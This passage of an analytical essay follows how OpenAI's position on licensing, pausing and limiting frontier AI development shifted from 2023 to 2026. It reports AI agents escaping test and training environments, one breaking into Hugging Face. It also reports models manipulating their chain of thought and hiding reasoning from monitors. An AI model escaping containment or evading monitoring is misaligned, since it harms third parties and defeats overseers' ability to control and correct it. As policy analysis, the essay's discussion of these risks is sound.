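Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line for requiring a licence. Altman said that a threshold of training compute would be the easiest to define, though regulators would have to adjust it, for instance by lowering it as developers found more efficient methods. Such a threshold determines which models need a licence but does not limit how fast compute may grow. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that could help create new biological agents, or one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's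 beliefs".

These were the first concrete tests Altman had offered for when stricter oversight should begin. He gave them off the cuff and would have preferred to send Ossoff a more thoughtful answer later. The persuasion test is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hirono earlier in the hearing, that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, particularly with an election due the next year. Marcus had cited a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Depending on how much influence counts, existing models may already have met the persuasion test.

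## What OpenAI has said since about when the point comes

On 22 May 2023, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman returned to the idea of a growth limit in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with two of the company's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" to a certain rate per year. In February, Altman had wanted to limit the growth of compute instead, and the founders gave no reason for the change. They also wanted a new organization to back the agreement, whereas Altman had earlier mentioned only the developers.

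That organization would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It could inspect any AI effort above a certain threshold, require audits and restrict deployment. It could presumably also examine a training run before it starts, but the founders did not propose this, so OpenAI's list no longer included review before training as a separate item.

"Governance of superintelligence", which OpenAI published in May 2023, opens with "Now is a good time to start thinking about the governance of superintelligence", but says the world will likely need an international agency to oversee the technology only "eventually". OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. The post does not mention the pause letter, but in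 effect it agrees with the Future of Life Institute that planning should start now, and disagrees that development should be restrained now. OpenAI also argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime". That is an argument against a permanent ban, while the Institute had asked for a pause of at least six months.

### Altman's change of tone in 2025

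Altman next testified before Congress on 8 May 2025, at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race against China. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". She also noted that he rarely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023.

Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to a machine transcript from Coconote. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized this as opposition to proposals that developers vet their systems before releasing them. The summary is broader than the exchange, because a developer can vet its own model, or hire outsiders to do it, without seeking government approval.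 Altman therefore did not reject the independent review he wrote about in February 2023.

However, Altman had come close to rejecting his own proposal for a licensing agency, as the policy analyst Peter Wildeford pointed out in comments quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Altman was also unenthusiastic about a milder measure. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, should set AI standards, he said "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful. In 2023 he had called public standards important without qualification.

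In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* returned to coordination among developers, recommending that the leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce racing.

### "At some point in the future"

OpenAI's statements in 2026 came closer to naming a condition for slowing down. On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". "When needed" is as vague as "at some point", but they also explained why they expected the need to arise. They believed that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, and that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research by March 2028.

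In a newspaper article on 1 July, Altman proposed a forum that would share AI technology with countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This adds an incentive that a purely voluntary agreement among developers lacks.

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities.

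On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" the acceleration of AI development "may be so high that the world will need to pace" it.

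This wording is close to that of February 2023 and keeps both "at some point" and "may". But in 2023 the "may" applied to whether the safeguards would matter at all, and in 2026 it applies to whether development will accelerate that much. If it does, OpenAI accepts that the world "will need" to respond. OpenAI has thus named a condition, though it has not said how much acceleration would meet it. It has also changed who must act, from "the most advanced efforts" to "the world", which is more realistic about competition but makes it easier for any one company to wait.

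OpenAI's employees disagreed about how near the point was. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, signed the letter but said he did not know "whether or when" a deliberate slowdown might be necessary. Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff who also signed, thought developers had to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. Both could sign because the letter asks only for preparation. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Wildeford said that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

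### OpenAI's pauses and Pachocki's warning

OpenAI stopped some work again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

In 2023 Altman told the Senate that OpenAI would sometimes find something it did not understand and need to pause. OpenAI says this has now happened twice. It decided on both pauses alone and rivals could carry on, so neither was the pause the Institute had asked for. But OpenAI's complaint about the cost supports the Institute's view that competition discourages developers from stopping. Hugging Face was also the first to notice the problem in the July break-in, which shows a weakness in letting developers decide when to pause.

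OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan's article appeared. A written rule is better than "at some point", but its force is limited as long as OpenAI itself decides whether the rule applies.

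OpenAI has come closest to saying "That point is now" in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. "For much longer" still puts the limit slightly in the future, but the essay is far more urgent than anything OpenAI wrote in 2023.

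Current models work through problems in a written chain of thought, which researchers can read for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki's main evidence was his report that OpenAI could rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are getting better at manipulating their chain of thought, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

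Pachocki also gave two reasons to continue. He argued that defenders need powerful AI to protect computer systems against other AI, and that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in capability. Altman had made the second argument in February 2023. Pachocki concluded that developers should direct automated research toward safety and coordinate to slow down as needed.

Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). He also wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He announced that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before, because of the recent jump in capabilities. On taking a first step, he wrote that the "greater risk now is waiting too long". So in September 2026 OpenAI said "now"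 about legislation, but it had not set a date for a general slowdown.

### Echoes of the 2023 letter

When OpenAI published its June plan, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had also been a key factor behind the 2023 pause letter. Nolan paraphrased Wildeford in words close to the letter's, writing that the companies wanted the option to slow down "at some point" and outside support "when that point arrives".

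Nate Soares, who had commented on Altman's draft in 2023 and later signed the pause letter, objected to the same kind of hedge in the employees' letter, which said that society "may need the option to buy time". He called "may need" weaselly, although he accepted that such wording is usually necessary to get signatures. Mowshowitz defended the wording because it let people sign without agreeing on the date. He went further after the break-in, writing that "we are at or nearing a critical point". He thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt work to fix severe alignment problems.

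### Who reviews a model, and when

Outside testing at OpenAI has expanded since 2023, mostly for models that already exist. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in development, before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says outside assessors received early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as the versions proposed for launch. Access to checkpoints lets assessors find problems earlier than they could by auditing the finished model. But a checkpoint exists only once training has begun, so these tests are not the review before training that OpenAI wrote about in February 2023.

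METR, one of the outside organizations that have tested OpenAI's models, has also carried out a review that was not tied to a product launch. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. Apollo Research, another of these testers, includes an article titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments" in *Scheming research*, a list of its work. The title suggests that Apollo considers this kind of review necessary and still missing.

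Government review also still does not amount to a veto. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the US administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." He also said that working closely with government safety institutes "will become more important" as models improve. He was again describing a safeguard as something that would matter more later, although this time OpenAI was already using it.

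OpenAI wants Congress to make such evaluations compulsory. Its *Public policy agenda* would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models. But the proposal says the center should "not […] approve or block deployments", as *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* points out. By contrast, the agency Altman described to the Senate in 2023 could have withdrawn a developer's licence.

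Pachocki's essay goes further than this policy. He wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Such a bar could stop a training run, so it could serve the same purpose as review before training. OpenAI has proposed these bars but does not yet operate under them.

### From a limit on compute to a limit on capability

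Pachocki also revived the idea of an agreed limit in November, when he proposed limits for the whole industry with perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

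Under their plan, the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. This differs from the growth limit of February 2023 because a developer without adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold, however slowly it had got there.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the score depends on the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next. Suppose it gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better,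 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on capability covers progress from better methods as well as from more compute. In the earlier invented example, a growth limit let compute double each year, so that it reached 8 times its starting level after three years instead of 64. Suppose that better methods also double what developers get from each unit of compute every year. After three years, a model trained within the limit would be as capable as one trained by the old methods with 64 times the starting level of compute. The developers would have kept to the agreement and still reached the level of capability it was meant to delay.

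But compute is easier to check in advance. A developer can calculate how much compute a run will use before starting it, but can only forecast how capable the resulting model will be. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. A developer could therefore cross a capability limit by accident. Measuring perplexity during the run would reduce this risk, provided somebody has the authority to stop the run when the score reaches the limit.

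Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is OpenAI's most specific answer yet about when the point comes. It also suggests that the point is near, since Pachocki had reported in September that OpenAI's main monitoring method was becoming less reliable. His explanation gives some support to using perplexity as a measure, too. He wrote that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

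But as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Perplexity alone does not settle where the limit should be, because a score for predicting text does not show how far a model exceeds people at other work. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer that could not show adequate safeguards. But it fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, because OpenAI cannot break a limit whose value has not been set.

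A limit on perplexity would also mainly restrain pretraining. Developers could still improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for completing tasks. Pachocki himself had warned that a well-behaved model trained hard enough this way on very difficult objectives can learn to bend its reasoning to reach the goal. The limit could therefore encourage training that produces this problem. Combining perplexity with tests of what finished models can do might avoid that, but those tests would be harder to standardize than a single score.
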